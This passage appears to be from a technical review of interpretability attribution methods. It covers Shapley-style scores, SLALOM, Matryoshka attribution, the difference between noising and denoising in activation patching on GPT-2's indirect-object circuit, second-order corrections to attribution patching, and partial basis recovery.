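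SHAP, a widely used method of estimating Shapley values, and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Three methods that use only the network's behaviour near the input sometimes did much better on the tabular data: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) and LIME (which fits a linear model to the network's outputs on such copies). On images, where each pixel counted as a feature, all the methods did about as well as guessing.

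Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tabular data were simpler. If so, simplicity helps, but it helped the local methods much more than the complete ones. The image results are weaker evidence about completeness, since methods without that property failed too.

### Small changes and repeated queries

The gradient is by definition the output's rate of change at a feature's actual value. It therefore shows without error whether the output is sensitive to that feature within a small enough window around that value.

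Bilodeau and colleagues prove that complete scores remain unreliable even within a small window. Model B can reverse direction inside a window of any width, while its score still depends only on the outputs at 0 and 1. The gradient succeeds within a small window because it ignores the baseline, but it may be wrong about larger changes, including the removal of a component.

The most direct way to find out what a model does in a window is to run it there. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes when there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose the output cannot change faster than the features do, and the user wants a 90% chance of detecting a rise of 0.01 in the output when features move by up to 0.05. Their formula gives 5 runs at random points for one feature, about 22,000 for ten features that move together, and about 210 million for twenty. They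 also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case without further knowledge of the model. Repeated queries can therefore replace the score of a single component with only a few runs, but an exhaustive search for the joint behaviour of many components takes too many runs to be practical.

### How badly a sum fits a product

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu et al., 2025) studies the opposite situation, in which each feature is either present or absent and all the difficulty comes from interactions. For every set of features, it compares the sum of its features' scores with the true effect of inserting the set into an empty input. It does the same for deleting the set from the full input, and totals the errors over all 2ᵈ sets of d features.

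Their simplest case is a product of d features that are each 0 or 1, which is an AND gate. Insertion is easy to predict because scores of zero are wrong only for the full set, giving a total error of 1. Deletion is much harder to predict. Deleting any one feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, and deleting more changes nothing, so the scores in every non-empty set would have to sum to 1. This is impossible with two or more features.

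You et al. prove that the total error cannot fall below a bound that a computer can calculate for each number of features, d. They calculated it for up to 20 features and fitted curves to the results. For a single product, the least possible deletion error grew roughly as e^(0.665d), or 1.94 times for each added feature. For a sum of two overlapping products, the least possible insertion error also grew, roughly as e^(0.198d), or 1.22 times per feature. They state the exponential growth as a conjecture because it rests on the fitted curves.

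These growth rates overstate the problem because they describe total error, and the number of sets doubles with each added feature. For a product of 20 features, the least possible total deletion error is 184,755 over 1,048,576 sets, or about 0.18 per set. Scores of 0.1 for each feature achieve this minimum, but they are not complete, because they sum to 2 and the output is 1. The Shapley values, which are complete, are 0.05 each and are wrong by 0.5 per set on average, so requiring completeness nearly triples the error in this example.

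A small average error can be just as misleading. For example, a model with 18 features might output the sum of two products of 12 features each, with six features in common. Scoring every feature zero gives the wrong insertion effect for only 127 of the 262,144 sets, because the output is zero for all the others. But one of those 127 sets is the full input, where the output is 2 and the scores explain none of it.

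As a remedy, You et al. propose scoring groups of features instead of single features. A group's score counts towards an insertion only if the whole group is present, and towards a deletion if any member is missing. They prove that a polynomial whose terms involve m different groups of features needs at most m group scores to bring both the insertion and deletion errors to zero. This method is close to the expansion into single and joint terms, with one score for each nonzero term, so it has the same weakness with OR gates, which need a group for every combination of their inputs.

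Attributing a prediction to groups of features also requires finding the groups. Weiqiu You and colleagues train a system that picks up to 20 groups for each input, runs an existing network on each group separately and takes a weighted sum of the results. On a set of ImageNet photographs, this system had an error rate of 26.7%, the lowest of the self-explaining models they compared, while the original network had 9.7%. The group scores add up exactly to the new system's output, but that system is a less accurate replacement for the network that someone wanted to explain.

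### Why attention resists a sum over words

*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) shows that a transformer cannot compute a sum of separate weights, one for each token of its input. If "perfect" has a weight of 1.5, an additive model must output 1.5 for "perfect" and 3 for "perfect perfect". But the attention weights in a head sum to 1, so the head outputs a weighted average of the information at each position. If all the tokens are identical, that average is the same however many there are, so the later steps receive the same input and give the same output. This is true at every layer, so adding layers doesn't help. The only exceptions are trivial, such as a constant output or one that the first token fully determines.

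The proof leaves out positional embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's position. With them, a network could in principle distinguish one "perfect" from two. Leemann and colleagues reply that the network would then have to undo the softmax for every possible input, which they argue is infeasible for a network of any reasonable size. The proof also doesn't apply when every text starts with a fixed token, as in BERT. Each added "perfect" reduces the fixed token's share of the attention, so the output can depend on the number of copies.

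The practical evidence therefore matters more than the proof. Leemann and colleagues trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, with their positional embeddings, on random strings from a ten-word vocabulary whose labels followed a sum of word weights. They then tested the models on strings of different lengths that repeated the word "perfect". The transformers' outputs were nearly constant, while simple fully connected networks roughly followed the sum. SHAP scores for BERT and GPT-2 were too high on short strings and too low on long ones. This is a severe test, however, because strings of a single repeated word are unlike the training data.

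The result rules out a transformer that is exactly additive over every possible text, but a good additive approximation may still exist for one text with a few words removed, which is the case where people normally use LIME and SHAP. The result is also about input tokens, so it does not directly establish whether the effects of heads or learned features add.

As an alternative, Leemann and colleagues propose a model called SLALOM, which gives each token t two scores, a value v(t) and an importance s(t). The predicted output, in log-odds, is an average of the values weighted by importance:

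F = Σ αᵢ v(tᵢ), where αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(tⱼ))

Suppose "great" has value 3 and importance 2, and "the" has value 1 and importance −1. Alone, "great" gives an output of 3 and "the" gives an output of 1. Together they give 2.9, because "great" receives 95% of the weight. So "the" raises the output when it is alone but slightly lowers it when added to "great", and no single score for "the" can express both effects.

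When Leemann and colleagues deleted up to ten random tokens from real reviews, SLALOM's predictions had up to 70% lower squared error than the next best method's. On a standard test that uses only the ranking of the tokens, SLALOM tied with SHAP. SLALOM's second score seems to help more with the size of effects than with their order.

SLALOM still represents only one kind of interaction. Its output always lies between the lowest and highest values of the tokens present. If "good" has a positive value and "bad" a negative one, then "not" needs a negative value to make "not good" negative and a positive value to make "not bad" positive. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not cover the meaning of phrases.

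### Giving up completeness and linearity

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues also doesn't cover methods that have neither of the two properties the theorem assumes. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, September 2026) introduced such a method. It learns to rank a network's components so that, for every k, keeping only the first k preserves the behaviour as well as possible.

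Every component starts with a score of zero. Each training step then has four parts:

1. Draw a random number k, between 1 and one less than the number of components.
2. Turn the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that sum to k, by adding the same constant to every score and applying a sigmoid (an S-shaped function).
3. Run the network with each component's output replaced by a blend. A weight of 1 keeps the component's own output, and a weight of 0 substitutes its value from a contrasting prompt.
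4. Measure how well the network still gives the original answer, and adjust all the scores by gradient descent to improve it.

The scores are not complete, because only the differences between them matter. Adding 5 to every score changes their sum but leaves the weights the same. The scores are not linear either. If the network had only one component, its weight would be k regardless of its score, so its score would stay at zero. Linearity would then require every component of an additive model to score zero.

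Arora and colleagues report the best result on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests how well methods find circuits in four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. Matryoshka attribution scored 5.6 on the hidden test set, and the runner-up scored 1.95. The benchmark measures the share of the full model's logit difference in favour of the right answer that a circuit recovers, averaged over circuits of different sizes. A circuit that matched the model at every size would score about 1. At 5.6, the circuits' logit difference is on average several times the full model's, presumably because they leave out components that reduce it. The method therefore succeeds at finding components that favour the right answer, but its circuits do not reproduce the model's behaviour.

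Arora and colleagues recognise that the measure has no upper limit and that large circuits dominate it. They add a second measure, which counts how often a circuit prefers the right answer. This gives small circuits more weight. On this second measure, their method was ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the kind of component.

A method that escapes the theorem can still fail, since one that assigns scores at random is also neither complete nor linear. The theorem also covers any rule for reading complete scores, including one that first subtracts their average, because the subtraction makes the scores incomplete but adds no information. Arora and colleagues prove that, under plain gradient descent, the first step of their own method gives almost exactly such scores on average. They are integrated gradients with their average subtracted and, in the standard version,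 more weight on the middle of the path. One way of drawing k removes the extra weighting. Any advantage over integrated gradients must then come from the later steps, when the scores respond to how components affect partly altered networks.

Their better argument is that the method optimises the task it is used for, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommended. This makes it a reasonable way to choose which components to keep, but the resulting order does not show, for example, what happens when one component is turned up by 10%. There is also no proof that the training finds the best order.

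A single order may not contain the best set of every size. In the earlier example where A and B form an AND worth 10 and C independently adds 1, the best single component is C but the best pair is A and B. An order that starts with C is therefore wrong at size two, and any other order is wrong at size one. This may be a minor problem in practice. When Arora and colleagues trained two older methods separately for different circuit sizes, both produced nearly nested sets.

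## What patching one component measures in a language model

Most researchers who look for circuits patch one component at a time, record how far the output moves and keep the components that moved it most, rather than computing Shapley values or training an ordering. Noising and denoising can pick out different components, as the AND and OR gates showed. Vaidvanathan and colleagues derived the exact difference between the two measurements for any component of a transformer, then measured it in models ranging from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1.

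### Four runs and two effects

Take a clean prompt, a corrupted prompt and one component M, such as an attention head. M adds its output to the residual stream. Everything else that arrives at that point (the stream from earlier layers and the other heads in the same layer) goes around M, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues call it the bypass. M and its bypass can each carry a clean value, written 1, or a corrupted value, written 0. That makes four possible runs, with outputs Y(bypass, M):

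- Y(1, 1) is the ordinary clean run.
- Y(0, 0) is the ordinary corrupted run.
- Y(1, 0) is noising, a clean run with M's corrupted value inserted.
- Y(0, 1) is denoising, a corrupted run with M's clean value inserted.

Noising measures the natural indirect effect (NIE), and denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE). The difference between them is the interaction (INT):

NIE = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)

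PIE = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)

INT = NIE − PIE = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0)

So NIE = PIE + INT. If the four outputs are 4, 0, 3.5 and 2, in the order listed, then NIE is 0.5, PIE is 2 and INT is −1.5. M hardly seems to matter if we noise it, even though denoising it restores half of the behaviour.

The names come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides an effect among the routes it takes. Usage varies, and Judea Pearl originally used "natural indirect effect" for what is called PIE here. INT has the same form as the pair term in the expansion into single and joint terms, where the pair is M and its whole bypass. INT is positive when M has a larger effect while the rest of the network carries clean information, and negative when M has a smaller effect under that condition.

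NIE is the same as the removal effect. PIE is close to the solo effect, but the two differ for components in series. The value that denoising inserts comes from a complete clean run, so it already depends on every earlier component. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit for "Prize" when both words are present there. Denoising only the neuron restores the answer, because the neuron's clean value already depends on the head's clean output. But denoising only the head has no effect on the answer, because "Peace" is still corrupted.

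Vaidvanathan and colleagues treat PIE as the component's own effect and INT as an extra term that noising includes. This is a convention, because swapping the clean and corrupted prompts leaves INT unchanged, while NIE and PIE trade places and change sign. One could equally call NIE the basic effect and INT the part that denoising leaves out.

### What makes the interaction large

Let Ψ be the output as a function of the residual stream at the point where M writes to it. Going from the corrupted prompt to the clean one changes M's output by a vector δ_M and the bypass by a vector δ_B. Now imagine making the two changes gradually, with s running from 0 to 1 for M and t from 0 to 1 for the bypass. NIE is the change in output along s when t = 1, and PIE is the change along s when t = 0. Their difference is therefore the amount by which the slope in s changes as t increases, added up over the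 whole square of s and t values. In symbols:

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here H̄ is the Hessian of Ψ, the matrix of its second derivatives, averaged over that square. So |INT| is at most the product of the length of δ_M, the length of δ_B, and the greatest curvature of Ψ in the square. INT is zero if either change is zero, or if everything downstream is affine over the states involved.

Suppose the output is z², where z is the stream's value along one direction, and the corrupted value of z is 0. M adds 2 to z and the bypass adds 3. The output is 4 with M's change alone, 9 with the bypass's change alone and 25 with both, so PIE is 4, NIE is 16 and INT is 12. The formula also gives 12, because the second derivative of z² is 2 and 2 × 2 × 3 = 12. A curved response causes no interaction when only one component drives it, but many components in a residual stream write along the same direction, so their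 effects interact.

The bound suggests that noising and denoising should agree when the two prompts produce similar activations. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked every head in each model by NIE and again by PIE, then computed the correlation between the two rankings. In GPT-2 Small, the correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt changes one word between singular and plural, and 0.603 on a test of gender bias. On the names task (completing the sentence about John and Mary), it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names.

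The correlation was 0.513 on Greater-Than, a task with prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the completed year should be later than 1732. Correlations were lower in larger models, down to 0.15 for the names task in GPT-2 Medium and 0.10 for Greater-Than in GPT-2 XL.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to how similar the prompts are in meaning. Similarity in meaning can only be a rough guide, because the Greater-Than corruption also changes a single item, the two-digit year. The theorem concerns how far the activations move and how curved the later layers are, and neither can be determined from the text of a prompt.

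A low rank correlation can also exaggerate how much the two rankings disagree. On the names task in GPT-2 Small, the head ranked 19th by PIE has an effect of 0.020 logits and the head ranked 133rd has an effect of −0.021. Well over a hundred heads therefore do almost nothing under denoising, and small errors can change their order. The correlation alone doesn't show whether the rankings disagree about the heads that matter, but the detailed results on the names task do.

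Benchmarks built from artificial networks mostly avoid the problem. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know the correct circuit in advance. Of 129 Tracr programs in a collection called InterpBench, 99 had an INT with magnitude below 0.00001 for every component and input pair. In the other 30, INT was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output. Tracr stores each variable in its own directions, and each operation reads only the variables it uses. An interaction can arise only if an operation combines M's output with something else that the corruption also changes, for example by comparing two counts. Good results on these programs are therefore weak evidence that a patching method will work on a trained model.

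### The circuit for indirect objects

The names task is called indirect object identification (IOI), and the right answer is the name that appears only once. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced the circuit that performs it in GPT-2 Small. Over 100,000 test sentences, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the repeated name's, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time.

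Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits using path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen routes. They first found the heads that directly affect the answer, then the heads that affect those, and so on. Their circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups. The table also shows the range of effects, in logits, that Vaidvanathan and colleagues later measured in each group using a corrupted prompt with three unrelated names.

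| Group | Heads | Job | PIE (denoising) | NIE (noising) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | Copy information about each token to the next position | −0.01 to 0.00 | 0.06 to 0.45 |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | Detect that a name has appeared before | −0.14 to 0.00 | 0.17 to 0.54 |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the repetition by a second route, using the Previous Token heads | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.11 to 1.08 |
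| S-Inhibition | 4 | Steer the Name Movers' attention away from the repeated name | −0.02 to 0.25 | 0.51 to 1.21 |
| Name Mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output | 0.82 to 2.58 | −0.47 to 0.38 |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to | −1.61 to −0.85 | −1.25 to −0.83 |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Support the answer when the Name Movers are missing | −0.36 to 0.48 | −0.36 to 0.34 |

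Wang and colleagues found the last group by accident. To check that they had not missed any Name Movers, they removed all three at once, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the search with those heads removed, other heads had taken over, and they kept the eight with the largest direct effects. Only four of these behave much like Name Movers. Of the rest, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two attend mainly to the repeated name. They suggest that dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network, may have encouraged this redundancy.

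Testing heads one at a time in the intact model would not have revealed the takeover, because it happens only after a group of heads has been removed. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a demanding test of completeness for circuits. For any set K of the circuit's heads, the circuit without K should perform about as well as the whole model without K. Their circuit passed when K was a random set or one of the seven groups. But a greedy search found sets for which the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09 logits, most of the original 3.56, so the circuit mispredicts the effect of removing some heads together.

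### Which heads each ranking misses

Head L9H9 (head 9 of layer 9, counting from zero) is a Name Mover. In the experiments of Vaidvanathan and colleagues, inserting its clean output into a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575 (its PIE), the largest increase for any head. Corrupting its output in a clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294 (its NIE), which ranks 12th. INT, which is NIE minus PIE, is −2.281.

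Another Name Mover, L9H6, ranks second by PIE (1.085) but 142nd by NIE (−0.473). The negative NIE means that corrupting this head alone makes the model slightly better at the task. A researcher who ranked heads by noising would therefore discard one of the three heads that write the answer. The four backup heads that most resemble Name Movers also drop, from between 4th and 12th by PIE to between 15th and 128th by NIE.

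Heimersheim and Nanda argued that backups usually weaken a head's score without hiding it. They cite a finding that backups made up for about 70% of a lost contribution, which leaves about 30% visible. If PIE measures a head's contribution, noising captures only 11% of L9H9's and gives L9H6's the wrong sign.

Ranking by PIE instead would fix these errors but introduce others. The nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads are all among the top 26 by NIE. They rank between 19th and 139th by PIE, and only one, the Induction head L5H5, stays in the top 26. L5H5 has a NIE of 1.082, the second highest in the model, and a PIE of 0.020.

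These nine heads signal which name occurred twice, which directs the Name Movers to "Mary" in the clean prompt. Denoising inserts that signal into a corrupted prompt about three other people. However well the signal redirects attention, there is no "Mary" to copy, so the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" barely changes. L9H9 has a high PIE because its clean output already contains "Mary", so its PIE includes the effects of earlier heads in the clean run.

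Using a corrupted prompt that swaps the two names would make the noising and denoising rankings agree again, but Vaidvanathan and colleagues report that NIE then ranks all four Induction heads outside the top 26. Presumably the swapped sentence still repeats a name in the same position, so a head that signals that position has nearly the same output on both prompts. Noising and denoising can agree closely because the experiment no longer tests part of the mechanism.

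All these figures are averages over 1,000 pairs of prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of PIE across prompts is larger than the absolute value of its mean, so a head's average score is a poor guide to its effect on a particular prompt.

### Removing heads together

INT describes how a head interacts with the rest of the network as a whole. To find out which partners are involved, Vaidvanathan and colleagues also measured the cross-interaction of two heads, or of two groups:

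xINT(A, B) = (effect of removing both) − (effect of removing A) − (effect of removing B)

Removal here means noising. Larger sets have further terms of this kind, as in the earlier expansion but started from the intact network.

The sign is easy to misread because INT and xINT both compare A's effect in two states of B but subtract in opposite orders. INT is A's effect with B clean minus its effect with B corrupted, while xINT subtracts the effect with B clean from the effect with B corrupted. If B is the whole bypass, xINT is therefore exactly −INT. In an AND gate, removing A, B or both lowers the output by 1, so xINT is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. INT for the same gate is +1, because A has an effect of 1 when B is clean and 0 when B is corrupted. An OR gate has an INT of −1 and an xINT of +1.

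Heads in series show the AND pattern. All 36 pairings of an S-Inhibition head with a Duplicate Token, Induction or Previous Token head have a negative cross-interaction. The largest in magnitude is −0.503, between L8H6 and L5H5. Removing these two heads separately causes drops of 1.214 and 1.082 logits, a total of 2.296, but removing both causes a drop of only 1.793 because L5H5 has less to contribute to once L8H6 is gone.

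Overlapping components show the opposite pattern. In the Greater-Than task, removing the MLP of layer 1 lowers the score by 0.374, and removing the MLP of layer 2 lowers it by 0.517. Removing both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops. Single removals understate the pair's importance because each MLP partly compensates when the other is removed.

However, the sign of an interaction alone does not identify a mechanism. Each S-Inhibition head also has a positive cross-interaction with each Negative Name Mover, even though these heads are not backups for each other. Removing the S-Inhibition head L8H6 halves the harmful effect of the Negative Name Mover L10H7, from −1.25 logits to −0.62. The earlier heads in the series and the Negative Name Movers all have a positive INT, but their cross-interactions with the same S-Inhibition heads have opposite signs.

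Some of the heads labelled as backups also don't act as backups. Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe the negative INT of the Name Movers and their look-alikes as backup compensation. But when the Name Movers are removed, the effects of three of the four look-alikes change by 0.02 or less, whereas compensation should make each effect larger. The backups whose effects increase are mostly ones that don't resemble Name Movers. L10H2's effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2 switches from hurting by 0.36 to helping by 0.24.

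L10H7's effect changes even more, from −1.25 to +0.27 when the Name Movers are removed. This is a change of about 1.5 logits, compared with about 1.1 for all eight backups combined. So the Name Movers look dispensable in good part because removing them also removes L10H7's negative effect, which had been counteracting theirs.

Whole groups produce the most striking case. Removing the 26 heads of the circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75. Removing the other 118 heads lowers it by 1.44. If the effects added, removing all 144 would lower it by 6.19, but the measured figure is 3.68. The cross-interaction between the two groups is −2.52, and apart from rounding the sum works out:

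4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 ≈ 3.68

Removing every head therefore does less damage than removing only the circuit, and this held for 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The 118 heads outside the circuit contribute 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit is intact. Once the circuit is gone, they push the model towards the wrong name, so removing them raises the logit difference by 2.52 − 1.44 = 1.08. A single number can't describe these heads' contribution, because its size and sign depend on whether the circuit is intact.

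### What single patches leave untested

One might hope to infer such interactions from enough single patches, using many different replacement values. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, explain why this can fail. Suppose head A feeds head B, B's output b normally equals A's output a, and both are 1 on the clean prompt. Compare two hypotheses about the final output:

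y = b

y = b + 5(a − 1)(b − a)

Patching A to 0 also sets B to 0, and both hypotheses give 0. Patching B to 0 leaves A at 1, and both hypotheses again give 0. They also agree for every other replacement value, because a single patch always leaves either a = 1 or b = a, so the extra term is zero. Only patching both sites can distinguish the hypotheses. With a = 0 and b = 1, the first gives 1 and the second gives −4.

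Kadu and colleagues calculate how much single patches can miss in this way. If the connections are linear and the candidate hypotheses are polynomials up to degree three, single patches leave 30% of the dimensions of the hypothesis space untested with two sites and 71.4% with five. Single patches miss less with other connections. They can miss only polynomials of degree five or more through an idealised normalisation step, and none through an idealised softmax.

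Real activations don't fall on exact lines. In 185 runs on GPT-2 Small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, single patches could in principle distinguish every pair of hypotheses in the class, but the evidence they gave was often weak. In 171 of the runs, the interaction term that the connection predicts had a mean square more than ten times as large when both sites were patched together as when only one was.

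The interaction measured by a joint patch is sometimes small. Kadu and colleagues changed an S-Inhibition head and measured how much this altered the effect of a Name Mover's output on the logits. In the median run, the effect changed by 2.62% of its typical size. The changes were also small in a preregistered replication on 24 new prompts, but Kadu and colleagues call the result exploratory because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

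This is compatible with the large interactions in the same circuit because the experiment held the Name Mover's output fixed. An S-Inhibition head works mainly by redirecting the Name Mover's attention, which changes that output, so fixing the output blocks this route. The experiment tested whether the rest of the network responds to a given Name Mover output in the same way regardless of the S-Inhibition head, and it very nearly does.

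Wang and colleagues found another nearly additive part of the circuit. The S-Inhibition heads send two signals, one about the position of the repeated name and one about the name itself. When Wang and colleagues altered these signals separately and together, a weighted sum of the two predicted the logit difference with a mean error of 7% of its normal value.

### When a gradient replaces the patch

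All the scores so far come from real interventions, which need a separate run for every component and every prompt. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads and hundreds of thousands of neurons, so researchers often use attribution patching instead. This method computes the gradient of the output with respect to every activation in a single backward pass, then multiplies each gradient by the change a patch would make to that activation. The estimate can be wrong even for a component patched alone if the output curves in response to it, as y = a² + 3b does in response to a.

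Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse the error with a Taylor expansion. Let F(a) be the output score as a function of one component's activation a, and let δ be the change that the patch makes. Then:

F(a + δ) − F(a) = ∇F · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The left side is the true effect of the patch. Attribution patching keeps only the term ∇F · δ. H is the Hessian of F at a, so the next term measures how much the slope changes along δ. If the curvature doesn't change too abruptly, the remainder grows no faster than the cube of the length of δ.

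Their reliability score compares the first omitted term with the estimate itself:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |∇F · δ|)

A score well below 1 suggests a sound estimate, while a score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. The correction adds the omitted term, ½ δᵀHδ. This term requires only the product Hδ, which a second backward pass can compute without forming the whole Hessian. In total, the calculation takes about three times as much compute as a single backward pass.

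For a large change, one correction may not be enough, so Zhang and Wang also divide the patch into K equal steps and correct the estimate for each step. Take F = a³ and a patch from 1 to 3. The true effect is 26, and attribution patching estimates 6. The omitted term is 12, so R = 2 and the corrected estimate is 18. Using two steps raises the corrected estimate to 24 and cuts the error from 8 to 2, consistent with the proof that the error bound shrinks as 1/K².

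Earlier corrections used the curvature at the patched component, for example that of a neuron's activation function. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole downstream network was between 2 and 66 times as large as this local curvature, and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting with the local curvature gave errors above 750%, far worse than no correction.

The method was tested on the names task, Greater-Than and factual completion. The table shows the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

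| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| GPT-2 Small, Greater-Than | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% |

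The correction works very well for two of the models on the names task. In Pythia-410M, the patch is so large that a single step overshoots and doubles the error. On factual completion, between 32% and 64% of the error remains after five steps, depending on the model. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that finer steps should drive the error towards zero. Integrated gradients along the same path, with ten steps, leaves almost the same amount of error on these tasks. Either the output changes too irregularly along the path for ten steps to capture, or some of the error has another source.

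Head L4H11 in GPT-2 Small shows what the correction can do for one component. Its true effect on the names task is 0.765, which ranks it 7th. Attribution patching estimates 0.174 and ranks it 27th, so a circuit of the top 26 heads would omit it. Its reliability score of 1.32 flags the problem, and a one-step correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head is back in the circuit, though the corrected figure is still only about half of the true effect. (Zhang and Wang call L4H11 a duplicate-token head, but Wang, Variengien and colleagues identified it as a Previous Token head.)

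The reliability score catches most bad estimates but also flags many good ones. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that bad. False alarms do little harm here, since they only lead to unnecessary corrections. On the names task in GPT-2 Small, correcting only the heads flagged at a stricter threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the full improvement with 28% of the computation.

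*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses exact patches to correct attribution patching's estimates. On a single prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign, so the method patches a small sample of components exactly and shifts all the remaining estimates by the sample's median error. For neurons in Gemma 2 9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to exactly patch the components with the largest estimates.

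The gradient's errors also recur from prompt to prompt. Zhang and colleagues measured effects on a few prompts and used them to correct the gradient's estimate of each head's average effect on later prompts, which cut the error on factual completion by 75% to 79%. Using the measured prompts' average effects as the estimate was 6 to 15 times worse, so the advantage comes from learning the gradient's errors.

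More accurate scores for single components can lead to better circuits. Zhang and Wang tried their five-step correction in six settings of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, scoring edges instead of heads. In five of them, the correction beat both plain gradients and a version of integrated gradients, both in how much performance the circuits recovered and in how closely they matched the full model. The exception was Gemma 2 2B on the names task.

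But the correction improves only the estimated effects of patching one component at a time. When a researcher patches components i and j together, the expansion gains a term δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ, where Hᵢⱼ holds the second derivatives that involve both. The correction computes each component's curvature with itself but omits these mixed terms. Zhang and Wang note that the number of Hessian-vector products needed to measure them grows with the square of the number of components. Their guarantee for the selective method therefore bounds the error in the sum of the separate effects, which may differ from the joint effect. Zhang, Zheng and Wang also say that accurate isolated effects from their method do not imply that a circuit will be faithful when many components are patched at once.

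For example, suppose the output is x₁x₂, with both components equal to 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The output is linear in each component when the other is held fixed, so attribution patching gives the exact effect of patching each one alone, which is −1. The reliability score is a perfect 0, and neither estimate needs correcting. But the two estimates add up to −2, while patching both components changes the output by only −1.

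## Why half of the right basis can give the wrong answer

Adding up separate scores for x₁ and x₂ gives a misleading account of the product x₁x₂. Finding only one of the two factors is also misleading, because an explanation that includes x₁ but leaves x₂ at a baseline of zero predicts an output of zero whatever the value of x₁. Researchers rarely find every direction that a mechanism uses. How the network combines the directions determines whether an incomplete set produces a weaker version of the behaviour or a different behaviour.

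### The directions that later steps read

The right basis for a mechanism is the set of directions along which changing the activation changes what the mechanism's later steps compute. This is a stricter requirement than spanning the activations, which only requires that every activation can be written as a weighted sum of the directions. Partial basis recovery means finding only some of the directions in the right basis.

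Suppose a model stores 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional part of its activation space, with one axis for each of 50 attributes, such as size or furriness. Each animal is a vector of length 1 that combines all 50 attributes, with coefficients of magnitude about 0.14 (1/√50). Some later circuits read a single attribute, for example to compare the sizes of two animals. Others read a whole animal, for example to recall that elephants are afraid of mice.

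The 50 attributes span these activations exactly, but they describe the elephant circuit badly. That circuit has one input, the projection of the activation onto the elephant vector. Describing this one connection in terms of attributes takes 50 connections, and the same 50 reappear in every other circuit that stores a fact about elephants.

Listing the animals and the attributes together doesn't help. For an elephant, the projection onto the elephant vector is 1, so that feature alone reconstructs the whole activation, and the projections onto the attributes reconstruct it again. Even with all the other animals set to zero, adding up the features at the values that the circuits read gives twice the activation. So the features that a network uses need not form a dictionary whose entries add up to its activations.

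A prediction about the circuit depends on what the circuit reads, which here is the projection onto the elephant vector. This is true even if the attributes are the real units and "elephant" is only a common combination of them, which may be a fair description of how the model represents elephants. Suppose a researcher has found 25 of the 50 attributes and sets the rest to zero. If the coefficients are equal in size, an elephant's projection onto the elephant vector falls from 1 to 0.5. A neuron that responds only above 0.7 would then give no output, even though the researcher has correctly found half of a spanning set.

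### What a missing factor takes with it

In the elephant example, the directions' contributions add up until they reach the neuron's threshold. The error is worse when a mechanism multiplies the directions, as in x₁x₂, because an explanation that includes only one factor also gets that factor's effect wrong.

A network that chooses among several answers has many such products, and each answer's logit weights them differently. A missing coordinate removes every product it enters and leaves the others in place. This can change the order of the answers, whereas shrinking all the logits by the same factor would not.

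### Addition modulo 7 on one circle

Addition modulo 7 works like a clock with seven hours: after 6 comes 0, so 5 + 4 = 2. The following mechanism is an idealised illustration, with a single circle and exact arithmetic. It places the numbers 0 to 6 at equal steps around a circle, so that a has the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), with w = 2π/7. The logit for each candidate answer c is

cos(w(a + b − c))

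This is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other. To compute it from the coordinates of a and b, the network needs four products:

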